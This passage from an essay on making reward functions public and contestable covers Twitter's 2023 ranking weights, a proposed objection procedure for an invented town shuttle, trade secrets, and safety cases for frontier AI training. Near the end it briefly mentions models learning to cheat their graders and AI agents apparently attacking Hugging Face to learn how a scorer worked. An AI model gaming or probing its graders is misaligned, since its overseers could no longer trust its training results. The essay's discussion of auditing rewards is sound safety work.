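In March 2023, Twitter, now called X, released much of the code that chose posts for its users' feeds. Shortly afterwards it added the weights for ranking them. A neural network predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in each of ten ways, and the program multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. This is a formula for ranking one post at a time, not a reward for a series of decisions, but its weights set exchange rates in the same way. Six of the ten were:

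| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 |
| Negative feedback, such as muting the author | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

With these numbers, outsiders could work out what the formula favoured. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friendly post and a 1% chance of replying to it. That post scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185. A quarrelsome post with a 2% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.5% chance of negative feedback scores 0.01 + 0.675 − 0.37 = 0.315, so it ranks higher even though the user is less likely to like it and more likely to mute its author.

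The company also explained that its engineers had first set the weights so that each reaction contributed about equally to the average score, then adjusted them from time to time to improve "platform metrics". It didn't name those metrics, which are what a critic would most want to know about.

Outsiders couldn't check the probabilities, because the company didn't release the trained network or its data. They also couldn't confirm that the live service used the published weights, or see when it changed them. Experiments with real users can answer some questions that reading the code can't. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The algorithm showed people more angry and hostile political posts, and users didn't prefer the political posts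 it chose to those in the chronological feed.

In January 2026, X's sister company xAI published the code of a new ranking system. The system still multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight, and the code lists the reactions that count, but xAI left out the weights' values for security reasons. Readers can tell that a reply raises a post's score and a report lowers it, but not how many replies offset one report. The 2023 release was therefore more useful to anyone who wanted to dispute the weights.

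### A workable challenge procedure

Published weights help the residents of Emeryville only if somebody has to answer their complaint. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) want the record to make design choices "auditable by third parties" and "contestable through litigation". But lawsuits are slow and expensive, so an operator also needs a simpler procedure. The one below is for the shuttle, and nobody has tested it.

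Anyone the shuttle affects should be able to object, including people who never ride in it, and groups should be able to object on their behalf. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) includes both requests for human intervention in a decision and tools that let outsiders scrutinise a system. The shuttle needs both. Staff can review a refusal the same day if a passenger claims that the road was dry, but a resident's objection to the collision penalty needs a fuller review.

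**What counts as grounds.** People shouldn't have to write a formula. They should be able to describe two trips, name an outcome or point to a level of risk:

| Ground | What the objector shows | What the operator checks again |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ranking | Two trips that the reward function puts in the wrong order | The order of those trips and of all pairs from earlier objections |
| Missing outcome | Two trips that score the same but differ in something important | Missing and redundant outcomes, then the accepted risk |
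| Unacceptable risk | The collision rate that the reward function accepts, and a reason for a lower one | The indifference point |
| Inaccurate record | A difference between the published reward and the code or logs | Whether every term in the code matches the record |

The operator shouldn't be the only judge of complaints about its own weights. In the freeway example, Caltrans decides whether later reports include the public's comments, so it could leave out the most damaging ones. For the shuttle, the town could appoint a panel with the power to order a change or suspend the service. When objectors want opposite things, the panel should follow the rule for combining interests that the operator published in advance, or explain why not.

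The panel should also have to answer every objection. Mehta and colleagues note that US agencies had to respond to each comment on an environmental impact statement, even irrelevant ones, and that this made their decisions more open. But it can take a lot of work. One project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments. To reduce the work, a panel could group objections that raise the same point and publish one answer to each group.

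Suppose a cyclists' group objects that the reward leaves out close passes. The panel agrees, and somebody suggests subtracting 5 points for each one. But 5 points is equivalent to 50 minutes on the road, and a normal trip with two unavoidable close passes would score 8 − 10 = −2, so the shuttle would not set off. The operator therefore asks residents how long a delay they would accept to avoid a close pass. If they say about 5 minutes, the penalty should be 0.5 points.

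Even this small change lowers the risk of collision that the shuttle accepts. A trip with two close passes now scores 7, and one that ends in a collision halfway, after one close pass, scores −101.5. The shuttle therefore sets off on this route only if the chance of a collision is at most about 6.5%, down from about 7.3%. Anyone reviewing the change should know this, even if they welcome it.

**How to log the change.** An entry for this invented case might read:

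| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.3, replacing 1.2 |
| Objection | Cyclists' group: close and wide passes score the same |
| Decision | The panel upheld the objection, with one member against because trips will take longer |
| Change | −0.5 for each pass within a metre of a cyclist |
| Reason for the weight | Residents would accept about 5 minutes' delay to avoid a close pass |
| Checks | No change in the order of earlier disputed pairs, and accepted collision risk down to 6.5% on the test route |
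| Result of retraining | Close passes down from 31 to 6 per 100 trips |
| Next review | In three months, or after any collision |

Software can keep much of this record automatically. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a system for revising the rewards of AI agents that stores each version with its parent version, the criteria that changed, new measurements and the reviews. Every published criterion needs at least one test, and requirements that nobody has managed to test stay on a list as unknown. The public could also use such a list to look for missing outcomes.

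The operator should save what happened on each trip as well as the total score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, recommends recording each part of the reward separately, along with the version of the code that calculated it. Engineers can then apply a new reward to old records without repeating the runs. For the shuttle, this would show which past trips lose points under version 1.3. It wouldn't show how a shuttle trained on version 1.3 would drive, so the operator still has to retrain the policy and run a new trial.

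### Gaming and trade secrets

Companies often object that people will exploit a published reward. Anyone who wanted attention on Twitter, including spammers, could see from the weights published in 2023 that answering the replies to their own posts might be worth far more than collecting likes.

This objection is strong when the people a system scores can easily fake what it measures. Passengers and cyclists have no obvious way to fake a collision or a 20-minute trip, so publishing the shuttle's weights carries little risk. Hiding a ranking system's weights gives it limited protection, because spammers can post thousands of messages and see what spreads, which ordinary users can't do. A platform could publish the outcomes and weights but keep its methods for detecting fake accounts secret. If that still led to too much abuse, it could publish the weights after a delay and give an independent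 auditor the current ones.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy when the reward function is short. A competitor who learned that the shuttle loses 100 points for a collision would still have to build the simulator, train the policy and test it. The argument is stronger for a language-model developer whose reward model or rubrics took years of expensive human judgements to build. The developer could still publish the criteria and their order of importance, and let an auditor see the rest.

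European case law points towards this kind of compromise. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. Under data protection law, she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and the court held that a complex formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The case was about one person's data, so it doesn't give the public a right to see a system's weights, but the same review by a regulator or court would suit a challenge to a reward function.

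### Safety cases for training

Most documentation duties apply when a company puts a system on the market or into use. By then, a strong learner has already had millions of chances during training to exploit the reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

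Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies already write safety cases in other industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

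OpenAI's initial guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Rewards and graders (the programs or models that score an AI system's work during training) don't have their own part. Adding one would be sensible, because a model can learn to cheat even in a well-contained training run. A safety case could include the reward's terms and version, each grader's known errors, an audit of high-scoring answers, and the results that would make the company stop the run.

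The company also has to decide whether the grader is part of the system whose safety it is arguing for. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system and will miss risks if they draw it too tightly. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how a scorer worked. A safety case that covered the model but left its scorer outside the boundary could have missed the reason for the attack.

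OpenAI had paused its frontier training when it published the guidelines. It resumed on 1 October with extra safeguards and no internet access for the models in training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These arrangements give someone the power to stop a model from advancing, but they don't give outsiders a way to challenge a reward.

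Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against a stricter use of safety cases, in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its argument for deploying a model unconvincing. He objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let work continue, so companies might carry on as before with "a stamp of approval". He also thinks a check before deployment may come too late, which supports reviewing training runs, as OpenAI proposes.

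His main objection applies less to claims about the reward than to claims about the whole model. An auditor can't yet prove that a frontier model is safe, but can check whether a grader accepts wrong answers, whether the code matches the record, and whether anyone changed the reward during the run. Passing all these checks wouldn't show that the model is safe, but failing one gives the company a specific fault to fix before training continues.
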